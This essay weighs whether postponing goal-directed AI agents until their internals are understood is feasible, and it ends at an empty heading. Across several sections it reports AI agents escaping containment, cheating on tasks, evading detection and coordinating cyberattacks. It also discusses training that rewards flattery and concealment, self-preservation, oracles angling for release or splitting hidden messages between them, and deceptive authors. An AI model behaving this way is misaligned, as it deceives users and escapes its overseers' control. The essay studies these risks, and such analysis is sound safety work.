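# Delaying goal-directed AI until its internals are understood: is it a feasible coordination strategy?

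## The proposal and what it assumes

The delay strategy would postpone building goal-directed artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or agents, until researchers understand what happens inside them. An agent selects actions for their expected effect on some outcome and carries them out, for instance by running code or buying a ticket. Meanwhile, people would keep using AI to predict, explain and answer questions. A predictive model estimates what is true or what comes next, such as the next word of a text, the shape of a protein or the chance that a scan shows a tumour.

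Modern AI systems are hard to understand because nobody designs their internals by hand. Training sets an enormous number of connection strengths, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the inner workings of the resulting models as still poorly understood. This seems more worrying when the system acts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that developers do not know how to set an agent's goals so as to rule out unwanted behaviour, and that self-preservation and power help achieve almost any goal. An agent may also learn a goal that matches the intended one throughout training and testing and diverges from it only afterwards. Behavioural tests could miss this difference, but examining the agent's internals might reveal it.

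### How developers build a current system

In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. With text, the network predicts the next fragment, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the network's connection strengths (its weights) to make the right prediction slightly more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this goes on for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues a page of text when given the first half.

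Post-training then adapts the base model for use. Some of it is further prediction training on examples the developers picked. Most of the rest is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes an attempt, the attempt is scored, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect which answers people prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Unlike pretraining, which trains the model to predict existing text, RL reinforces whatever earns a good score, including methods that no developer had in mind.

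A newly trained model only outputs text, images or sound. To make it do things, developers add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan, use tools and act in a loop. When the model's output contains a command, such as a web search, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating until the task is finished. The channels that the scaffold opens, such as internet access or code execution, are the system's affordances. The same trained model can therefore answer questions or act as an agent, depending on its scaffold. RL is not specific to agents either, since developers also use it on chatbots that only reply. A delay could apply at any of several stages in this process, and the choice of stage matters a good deal.

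### Olah's microscopes

The idea of doing without agents took a recognisable form in a blog post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth and ability of a human mind.) Evan Hubinger based the post on long exchanges with Chris Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI working on interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Hubinger warned that the post gave his interpretation of Olah's beliefs, not necessarily the beliefs themselves. Olah commented that it was a "pretty accurate" description of his views at the time. He added that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the microscope idea and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term.

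The post's section "Building microscopes not agents" criticizes safety researchers for accepting that they have to build agents, despite talking a lot about avoiding races to the bottom. They accepted this because agents seem more competitive, and Olah mostly agreed with an essay by the writer Gwern that argues this. But no universal law compels anyone to build agents. Hubinger writes that they look like the default path because many people who think about AGI see them as the shortest path.

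The other path uses a predictive model as a microscope. Developers train it on a large body of data, researchers inspect it with interpretability tools to find out what it has learned about the world, and people use the findings to decide what to do and then act. Hubinger left open that "some automated way" of turning insight into action might replace the human, which would reintroduce a good deal of agency.

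A microscope AI is valuable for what people can learn from its internals, whereas oracles and tool AIs are valuable for their output. An oracle is a system that people use only to get answers. A tool AI computes and displays options but leaves every action to a human, as a route planner does when it lists three ways to the airport. Olah's example was Google Translate, which currently works as an oracle or tool by taking in a sentence and returning a translation. The corresponding microscope would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the network. A linguist could use it to study, for example, how the network relates the grammars of two languages, without asking it to translate anything.

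Commenters on the post disagreed about what makes a microscope safe. Ofer pointed out that developers must train its model like any other, so the difference lies in how people use it afterwards. Steven Byrnes attributed the safety to the model itself, which does not work out the downstream consequences of its outputs and so cannot choose them to manipulate anyone. An agent has to model such consequences even to vacuum a floor, while an oracle may or may not. The two views have different implications for a delay. If Ofer is right, safety depends on people's conduct, and anyone who copies the model and builds a scaffold around it removes the protection. If Byrnes is right, somebody has to find a training method that produces such a model, which he regarded as an open question.

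Hubinger lists four ways in which interpretability could help with safety, in Olah's order of importance. Microscopes come last, after auditing finished models for flaws, designing models deliberately and giving feedback on a model's reasoning during training. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive and was mostly betting on the other three, but he had not entirely given up hope. According to the post, microscopes might become viable if transparency tools became far better, or if the machine-learning community turned from chasing benchmark scores to understanding its models. Olah was trying to encourage that change through Distill, a journal he had founded to give researchers academic credit for such work. Even if the field stayed as it was, very good tools and a long lead over the next coalition might let the largest AI coalition stick with microscopes "for quite some time".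 It could use that time to work out how to align agents, or make them reliably pursue what people intend. Hubinger also suggested that the coalition might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a position that no rival could challenge.

The game of Go provided an early, informal test of whether microscopes work. In a review written about a year after the post, the researcher Daniel Filan noted that Go programs stronger than any human had been freely available for a couple of years. Players had learned a lot from the programs' moves and from their estimates of who was winning. To Filan's knowledge, they had learned nothing new about Go from the programs' internals, despite some attempts to visualise them. He was unsure whether this was due to a lack of trying. This is an old observation about one game, but Go looks like a favourable case, and all the benefit there had come from using the programs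 as oracles.

The delay strategy goes further than anything in the post, where Olah described a possibility and did not call for a ban or a treaty. The strategy also permits oracles and tools, which makes the delay easier to accept but still allows systems whose outputs people act on. The delay would end only when people understand what goes on inside the systems. Olah wrote instead about learning to align agents, which might take more than understanding them, or conceivably less. Objections to the strategy therefore do not necessarily apply to Olah's post.

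A more similar proposal in some respects is the "Scientist AI" of Bengio and colleagues. It has two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues intend it to help human scientists, to check agents' proposed actions and block the dangerous ones, and to assist research on building smarter AI safely. It is an oracle in the terms above, but people are supposed to be able to read its theories. They hope to steer developers away from agents, but the checking role assumes that somebody has built agents anyway. That part of the proposal would still be useful if they failed to steer developers away, whereas a strict delay has no such fallback.

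### Agents in late 2026

When Hubinger wrote, a decision to forgo agents was mostly a decision about future systems. Agents are now the main product of the frontier developers. In November 2026 ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) described always-on assistants from several companies, including OpenAI's "dots", which can operate several of a user's computers, and Meta's Muse, which books tickets and audits subscriptions from a wristwatch for $20 or $100 a month. Developers also use agents in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 46 per cent in October. These are the company's own figures, and it adds that humans remain central to the work. New models also arrive quickly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launched flagships between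 9 and 18 November, according to the release dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

"Postponing agents" can now mean at least three things. Postponing their training means that developers stop using RL and similar methods to make new models better at pursuing goals, while existing agents stay in use. Postponing deployment means withholding agents from use or withdrawing them. If only public use is postponed, agents keep running inside the companies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how little outsiders know about systems that developers use internally. Postponing further improvement means keeping agents at about their present ability, regardless of how they might be improved.

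A freeze is the broadest of these demands on developers' future work, and halting large training runs would not be enough to achieve it. The same report finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and developers can also improve scaffolding or fine-tune a model after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in a companion report on managing the risks of agents, observes that the standard division into development, deployment and operation suited earlier systems with fairly clear boundaries, but that the properties that matter for risk span more than one phase. A freeze also requires a way to tell whether capabilities have changed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues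 (2026) report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Four premises

Stated as an argument, the delay strategy needs all of the following:

1. Developers and regulators can separate predictive systems from agents, and the predictive systems are much safer.
2. Predictive systems are useful enough to make waiting bearable.
3. The companies and states able to build agents can find terms on which they will wait.
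4. The time gained yields the understanding that the exit condition requires.

The separation premise claims that agents are more dangerous than predictive models and that an inspector could tell the two apart. Either claim could be false even if the other is true. Predictive models are plainly useful, but the usefulness premise depends on how much people lose by not having agents, and that loss grows as agents improve. The premise about waiting requires that parties not defect by building agents while others hold back. How hard that is depends on how many parties could defect and how much they would gain. The last premise requires researchers to use the extra time and to have access to systems similar enough to the postponed agents for the findings to carry over.

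Someone who gave each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give all four together a chance of about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These numbers are only illustrative, but a plan can look reasonable at every step and still be more likely than not to fail.

The premises also depend on one another. Good interpretability tools would make microscopes worth having and bring the end of the delay closer. With poor tools, people would learn little from microscopes and the delay would have no natural end, although oracles and tool AIs would still be useful for their outputs. Better predictive models reduce what people give up by waiting, but they also make defection easier, since a strong model may need only some further training and a scaffold to become an agent. Capability that builds up unused in this way, and could be released quickly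 when the delay ends or breaks down, is called an overhang.

To be feasible, and not merely possible, a delay must meet three conditions. First, the relevant companies and governments must be able to get there from where they stand, which in late 2026 means freezing or withdrawing products that people already pay for. Second, the delay must be stable for long enough. The training pauses of 2026 show that a developer can stop for some weeks, but the length needed depends on how long the understanding takes, and nobody knows that in advance. Third, the value of better-understood agents must outweigh the benefits that people forgo in the meantime, the danger of an overhang, and the chance that less careful developers catch up while the careful ones wait. A delay that falls short of the full exit condition could still meet this third condition if the research done in the extra months reduced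 the risk by more than the waiting added.

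## What makes a system goal-directed

The working definition of an agent so far is a system that selects actions for their expected effect on some outcome. This describes a process inside the system, which inspectors can rarely see. They can more easily find out how developers trained the system, what it can access and how it behaves, but each of these suggests a different line between agents and predictive models. Whether a delay covers a given product therefore depends on the definition its drafters choose.

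### Four ways to draw the line

- By training method, a system is an agent if its developers used RL to reinforce outputs that scored well. It is a predictive model if they trained it only to match data. Training records settle the question, but they do not reveal what the training produced or what somebody later builds around the model.
- By internal structure, a system is an agent if it represents what its own possible outputs would cause and chooses among them on that basis. A weather model represents how storms develop but not what people do after reading its forecast, so it does not qualify. Steven Byrnes drew roughly this line in his comment on Olah's microscopes.
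- By affordances, a system is an agent if its outputs take effect without a person approving each one. A model that can run code on a server is an agent, and the same model in a chat window is not.
- By behaviour, a system is an agent if people can predict it better by assuming that it pursues a goal. Its training and its internals do not matter.

The tests of training and structure apply most naturally to a trained model, while the tests of affordances and behaviour apply to a whole system, including its scaffold. Some disagreements about whether something is an agent arise because one person is looking at the model and another at the whole system.

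### Display it or execute it

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished agents from tools. He criticised the Institute, a nonprofit that hoped to work out how to give a very powerful AI a safe goal, for assuming that such an AI would be an agent. In his description, both agents and tools first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would also score well.

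His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky granted that a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) could be fitted to the program's actions, as to any set of actions. But he argued that no single parameter drives the program, so nothing would lead it to trick anybody. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose the tool version of the second, and he thought this was true of nearly all software at the time. He also distinguished tools from the oracles people then discussed, which he understood as agents locked in a box. Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), nevertheless classed Karnofsky's tools as oracles, calling them "non-self-modifying planning Oracles".

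A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a thread about this part of the review, pointed out that the calculation in the first step needs a prediction function, which could predict either what happens if humans carry out the action or what happens if the program outputs it. For example, a route planner could estimate how long a driver would take to cross a bridge, or how long drivers will take once ten thousand screens recommend it. A planner that uses the second estimate chooses what to display based on the effect of displaying it. That makes it an agent by internal structure, although its second step is still only a display.

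Language models raise a further problem because planning and acting may not be separable in them. A chat model has no line of code that executes a finished plan, so a programmer can't replace that line with one that displays the plan. If developers trained the model to earn approval, its reply is the action, and showing the reply to the user carries the action out. Karnofsky acknowledged that some paths to AGI, such as black-box emulation of a human mind, might rule out a tool mode. A large neural network is also a black box in the relevant sense, although it is not an emulated mind.

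### Three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues define agency by three components, which they call pillars, and treat each as a matter of degree.

An entity is agentic if it can make choices, which requires affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the scope of the system's possible actions. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but paralysed, has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. It needs a persistent state, since the system has to keep track of its goal to pursue it. Intelligence covers knowledge, memory and the ability to reason with them.

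The middle component requires a system to have a preference among outcomes. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained only to assign accurate probabilities is not, because accuracy favours no particular answer. But if the developers count mistakes on one class twice as heavily, the classifier has a preference under this definition. A cancer-screening program that penalises missed tumours more than false alarms would presumably qualify too, though few people, if any, want to postpone such programs. The other two components therefore have to exclude most harmless systems.

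Bengio and colleagues hold that a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. Developers typically make it goal-directed through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Even without that training, a scaffold can use the model in a goal-directed way by writing a goal into its input at each turn, so that it outputs what a person with that goal would probably have written.

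They claim that the catastrophic dangers require all three components, and that removing any one would therefore mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. Their Scientist AI removes goal-directedness and, for redundancy, also restricts affordances. Developers can use the definition to identify what they might remove from a design. But it has no units, and an inspector could not use it to determine how much goal-directedness is too much.

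### A formal measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. A system's MEG score is how much better its decisions can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing blindly.

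The goal is a utility function U. The system's policy π gives the probability of each decision d in each situation s. To predict the policy, the measure uses a set of model policies, M(U). For every level of average utility that some policy could reach, the set contains the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other respect. Including all levels lets a clumsy agent count as goal-directed, and the randomness keeps the models from assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence. The score is then

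MEG(π, U) = max over m in M(U) of E_π [ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

where the sum runs over the system's decisions, n is the number of options at each decision, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. In a problem with a single decision, the model policies have a simple form. They choose d with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d). At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably.

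In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. Reaching the cheese has utility +1 and missing it has utility −1. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

1. The model policy moves towards the cheese with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)). This equals 0.8, the best match to the mouse, when β = log 2.
2. The average log probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50.
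3. A blind guess between two options gives log 0.5, or about −0.69.
4. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β may be negative and its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make such scores negative instead. The maximum also grows with the number of decisions, reaching 6.9 for ten choices like the mouse's, so a regulator could not apply one raw score limit to systems with tasks of different sizes.

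MEG depends heavily on which outcomes people choose to track. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, if one allows a rich enough set of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. One would have to track later effects, such as what readers do next. If a system pursues an outcome that nobody thought to record, its score will be misleadingly low. They recommend reading MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a low score does not establish that a system lacks goals.

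MEG also covers only the situations in which people observe the system, so like other behavioural tests it can miss a goal that diverges only after release. Computing the score requires running various policies in the system's environment, which is easy in a small grid and hard in an economy, and the computation may be intractable for large problems. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that reverse-engineering a network's learned algorithms might avoid some of these weaknesses, but judged interpretability too immature for it. The delay strategy is therefore somewhat circular, because the best test of which systems to postpone would need some of the understanding that people hope to gain by postponing them.

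Others doubt that better tools would help. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test the definition with cases such as a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves, so that random behaviour is also optimal. The formula seems to handle this case, since a mouse whose choices make no difference to its utility scores 0. Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time, and the same play may fit all three goals. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment in a small grid world, where they enlarged the goal region and computed the best policy for each size. When they searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the policy looked strongly directed at only the nearest goal squares, a narrower goal than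 the one it was optimal for.

Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the grid. If the mice compete, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. Their conclusion seems right about single-number scores for open-ended settings with many actors, where developers now deploy agents. It matters less when comparing two systems on one fixed task.

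### Do language models try?

MEG mixes up effort and ability, since an incompetent system that tries its hardest looks much like a competent one that does not care. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute it as

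GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it failed the task, and 0 means it did no better than chance. To take invented numbers, suppose a model has to build a high tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm. If it builds 16 cm, its score is 0.5.

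The 17 cm figure is the difficult one to obtain. Everitt and colleagues estimated it by splitting each task into subtasks and testing the model on each subtask alone. In the tower task, the blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one any number of times, but with random error. A separate test records how accurately the model estimates the height of a single block when that is its only task. A simulation then calculates which tower a model with that accuracy would build. A second task asks for two towers as close in height as possible. A third also requires the model to build the towers, while the environment randomly changes a fifth of its actions and sometimes inserts irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of these.

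Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three to five blocks and 30 runs per setting. Most models did not fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a suboptimal tower. Two GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but no better than the others when building came at the end of a longer task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests a fairly stable property of each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance only somewhat.

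These results undermine the idea that every capable language model is a relentless optimiser, at least for the models of early 2025. They are weaker evidence about the agents now on sale. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's responses, which made systematic evaluation difficult. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. This limitation matters more for a delay, because its proponents worry about goals that nobody wrote into a prompt. A model that saves effort on block towers might be pursuing another goal that its training instilled, such as keeping answers short.

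*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later examined both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, as it moved through text mazes of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference to the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, perhaps because keys are usually useful in games.

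They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the maze from the model's internal activity. Before the model started reasoning, a probe could identify about 70 per cent of the squares, though it blurred the positions of the goal and the model over nearby squares. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the maze the probe recovered. Many failures therefore looked like the model pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map. Another probe predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time just after reasoning, against 25 per cent for guessing, but its accuracy fell quickly for longer sequences of moves.

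This is some evidence, but not proof, that a language model can have the internal structure of an agent in a simple task. The researchers could alter the model's choices only by changing its internal activity in all layers at once and at certain positions, so they could not establish that the recovered map causes the behaviour. They also knew the goal in advance and could train their probes on labels for it, which an inspector searching for an unknown goal would not have.

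### Six hard cases

The table applies each definition to the same six systems. "Yes" means that the system counts as an agent.

| System | Training method | Internal structure | Affordances | Behaviour | Two-step contrast | Three pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | No | No | No | Yes | Tool | No |
| Pretrained model imitating a scheming character | No | Disputed | No | Yes, while the story lasts | Neither | Not by itself |
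| Chat model trained on human approval | Yes | Unknown | No | Partly | Unclear | To a degree |
| Reasoning model trained by RL on mathematics, no tools | Yes | Unknown | No | Yes, towards correct answers | Tool | To a degree |
| Coding agent | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Agent | Yes |
| Pure predictor in an automated loop | No | Whole system at most | Yes | Yes | Agent | Yes |

The route planner counts as an agent only by its behaviour. People can predict its suggestions almost perfectly by assuming that it minimises travel time. It would score 1 on the measure of Everitt and colleagues because it always uses its full ability, which is higher than the score of language models that are far more capable of causing harm. Its entry under internal structure is "no" on the assumption that it does not account for the effect of its own recommendations on traffic.

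The scheming character is harder to classify. A pretrained model given half a story about an AI that plots against its operators may continue it with a competent plot. The model outputs this text because it is a likely continuation, not because of what the text will cause. But to predict a schemer well, the model may have to represent the schemer's plans and weigh their consequences as the schemer would. The dispute in the table is whether that makes the model an agent or only a good author. Karnofsky's contrast does not apply, because no step calculates a best action.

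RL has rewarded the chat model for answers people approve of. The model may have learned to write good answers, or it may have learned to predict the reader's reaction and try to produce it. Only the second would make it an agent by internal structure. The mathematics model raises a similar but smaller question, because it selects steps for their effect on the final answer, but that effect may be limited to its own working. A delay based on training method would stop both models, although people mostly use them as oracles.

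The definitions agree only on the coding agent, and even there the entry for internal structure is a guess. In the last case, Bengio and colleagues describe a system that repeatedly asks a predictor what an agent would do to reach a goal, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. No part of the system was trained with RL and the predictor has no preferences, but the system as a whole pursues a goal. Training method and affordances, the two properties that inspectors could most easily check, lead to opposite classifications for this system, the chat model and the mathematics model, which make up half of the cases.

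### No natural boundary

A sceptic could argue from this that the distinction between tools and agents should be dropped. If one can fit a utility function to anything, and if agency comes in degrees along several dimensions, then "tool" and "agent" are labels for the ends of a range and "postpone the agents" has no definite meaning. Commenters on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* added examples of ordinary products in 2012 that acted without approval, such as scripts that check servers and send emails, and a robot that cleans a living room.

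Rules often divide a continuum at a point with no special significance. Driving ability doesn't drop suddenly at the legal blood-alcohol limit, and people don't suddenly mature at eighteen. Such thresholds are useful when officials can measure the quantity, when it tracks the harm reasonably well, and when the clearest cases fall on the right side. A rule on goal-directed AI should clearly cover a coding agent with free internet access and exclude a route planner. It can misclassify some systems between them and still be worth having, if the mistakes are tolerable.

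A threshold for agency is harder to set than one for blood alcohol, mainly because agency has several dimensions. If danger requires all three pillars of agency, as Bengio and colleagues claim, a rule could limit affordances and ignore the other two. But the pillars are not fully independent. Bengio and colleagues observe that even an AI confined to a sealed computer has some affordances, because it interacts with its operators. The better a system is at persuasion, the more it can achieve through a chat window. A limit on affordances that is adequate for today's models might therefore be too loose for their successors, even if those successors have no new tools.

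A threshold could also apply to either a model's use or its training. A limit on affordances governs use, so the same model can be legal in one place and illegal in another. A limit on RL would apply to a model wherever it is used, but it would ban chat models even for people who only ask them questions, and it would miss a model trained only to predict that is then run in a loop.

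## Whether a purely predictive system stays safe

Even if a regulator can tell predictors from agents, delaying agents gains little unless predictors are much safer. Predictors could sometimes cause harm and still be much safer, but not if they often ended up doing what people fear from agents, such as manipulating their users or working towards a goal of their own.

### The case for predictors

The basic argument for safety comes from Steven Byrnes, who argued in discussing Olah's microscopes that a system cannot deliberately manipulate anyone if it ignores the effects of its outputs. A weather model can be badly wrong about rain, but it won't change its forecast to influence what people do. Reinforcement learning offers no such assurance, because it reinforces whatever behavior earned the reward, even if that behavior was manipulative.

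In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post, Bengio used this difference to explain recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated cyberattacks. Developers use RL to train models to reason, use tools and behave in ways that human raters approve of. After training, a model behaves as if it were still being rewarded. Raters may approve of a response because the model flattered them or hid something from them, so this training also rewards flattery and concealment. A model may also pursue self-preservation and control because they help it achieve other goals, even though nobody rewarded them directly. Bengio presents these explanations as hypotheses, not experimental findings.

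He also names a second cause, which is a problem for the delay strategy. People with goals wrote the text that models learn to imitate in pretraining, and the patterns a model learns include those goals. This second cause would therefore still apply to an ordinary language model trained without RL. Byrnes also had doubts about prediction training. He half-joked about running it on an encrypted computer in an underground bunker, cutting the power and then digging the machine out to inspect the model. Even then, he thought, a misaligned system might have left manipulative traps on the hard drive.

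### Forecasts that make themselves true

A government might ask an oracle how likely a bank is to fail this month and publish the answer. If the forecast is low, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.10. If it is high, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.98. Both 0.10 and 0.98 would therefore be accurate forecasts if published.

However, the two forecasts do not score equally well. A common score for probabilities is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. A lower loss is better.

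- Publishing 0.10 gives an expected loss of 0.10 × 2.30 + 0.90 × 0.105, or about 0.33.
- Publishing 0.98 gives an expected loss of 0.98 × 0.020 + 0.02 × 3.91, or about 0.10.

A system that picks the best-scoring forecast will cause a bank run by predicting one, because a bank run is easier to predict than a normal month. It can do this without any hostility towards banks and without ever publishing a false number. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, gives a similar example in which a footballer who has to predict his own team's World Cup match can predict a defeat and then throw the game.

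This goes wrong only if something selects forecasts by how they score after publication. Training on old bank records doesn't do that, because the records stay the same whatever the model predicts. But a developer who runs several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best live record is selecting this way, perhaps without noticing.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, studied a more extreme case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest possible reward by escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would eventually lead people to release it. Such an oracle would give that answer however well its developers had sealed the computer. Armstrong and O'Rourke chose these pessimistic assumptions because a design that is safe under them should also be safe with a weaker system.

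### Counterfactual oracles

Their main remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody would ever read it. With some small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and is switched off, and only afterwards do people read its answer. The reward is

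R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity people ask about, o is the answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. Influencing readers earns nothing, since there are no readers whenever there is a reward. The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody sees it.

If the bank has a 0.10 probability of failing when no forecast is published, an answer of 0.10 still has an expected loss of 0.33 in an erasure. An answer of 0.98 now has an expected loss of 0.10 × 0.020 + 0.90 × 3.91, or about 3.52, because no depositor has seen it and panicked. The oracle therefore answers 0.10.

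Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. The network's error fell to zero when the forecast was erased before anyone saw it, but not when people saw it. So the user gets a correct answer to the slightly different question of what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. This is often the more useful question. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. The paper also describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

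The method works only for questions whose answers an automatic system can check, and the oracle must be unable to tamper with that system. To find out whether a treatment works, people must test it after an erasure, without having seen the forecast. They also must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The design controls the incentive that the reward creates, but a system that learned some other goal in training might not pursue the reward.

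Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design allows the oracle only a short list of answers, such as yes and no. People read the answers, so a prediction that a share will rise can still come true because investors believe it. Splitting a long answer between two oracles is also risky, because even if messages of up to five bits are safe, two oracles could each send five bits that together form a dangerous ten-bit message.

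### Predicting the wrong author

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) assume that developers have succeeded in building a model that only predicts, and ask how it could still be dangerous. They compare its training data to a camera's output. The model has learned what tends to appear in the data and what kind of world produces that data. It treats a prompt as an observation and infers the situation that most likely produced it.

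The better the output people request from a predictive model, the more likely the model is to predict the work of an AI. In chess, for example, the most likely source of an exceptionally strong game was a grandmaster in 1990 and a machine by 2022. If people request a full solution to the alignment problem, the model could predict the work of researchers who made an astonishing advance, or of a deceptive AI that wrote something resembling a solution in order to manipulate its readers.

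Some invented numbers show how the second explanation can be the more likely one. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance that a hostile AI wrote any given document. One in a million human documents looks like a full solution, compared with one in a hundred of the hostile AI's documents. Among a billion documents, about 1,000 of the apparent solutions come from humans and 10,000 from the hostile AI. The model should then assign about a 91 per cent probability that the author of an apparent solution is hostile, and it writes what such an author would write. This can be harmful even if the model isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues note that a human researcher doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence shouldn't be trusted either.

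Their preferred remedy is to make the model predict humans who work without AI. Developers could label training text with its date and web address, so that a prompt can specify a trustworthy source, or remove data that make the desired situation seem implausible. But a sudden human breakthrough would remain improbable, and the model may still infer a stranger explanation for it. Unless developers can solve this problem, the method is safe mainly in worlds where hostile AI was already unlikely. A successful delay might help a little by making hostile AI authors less plausible, but agents already exist and recent training text describes them.

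An accurate prediction can also leave out important facts. In a standard example, a model predicts the footage from a security camera pointed at a diamond. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the predicted footage would look the same as if nothing had happened. The model may represent the theft internally even though its output doesn't show it. The problem of getting such knowledge out of a model is called eliciting latent knowledge. If people choose plans by their predicted footage, they may choose one that looks good on camera but lets the diamond be stolen.

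Hubinger and colleagues still call careful prompting and fine-tuning of predictive models the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. Their argument supports the delay strategy as long as people ask the models for work that humans could plausibly have produced. It gives much less support to using predictors on problems that nobody has been able to solve.

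### Goals that emerge in training

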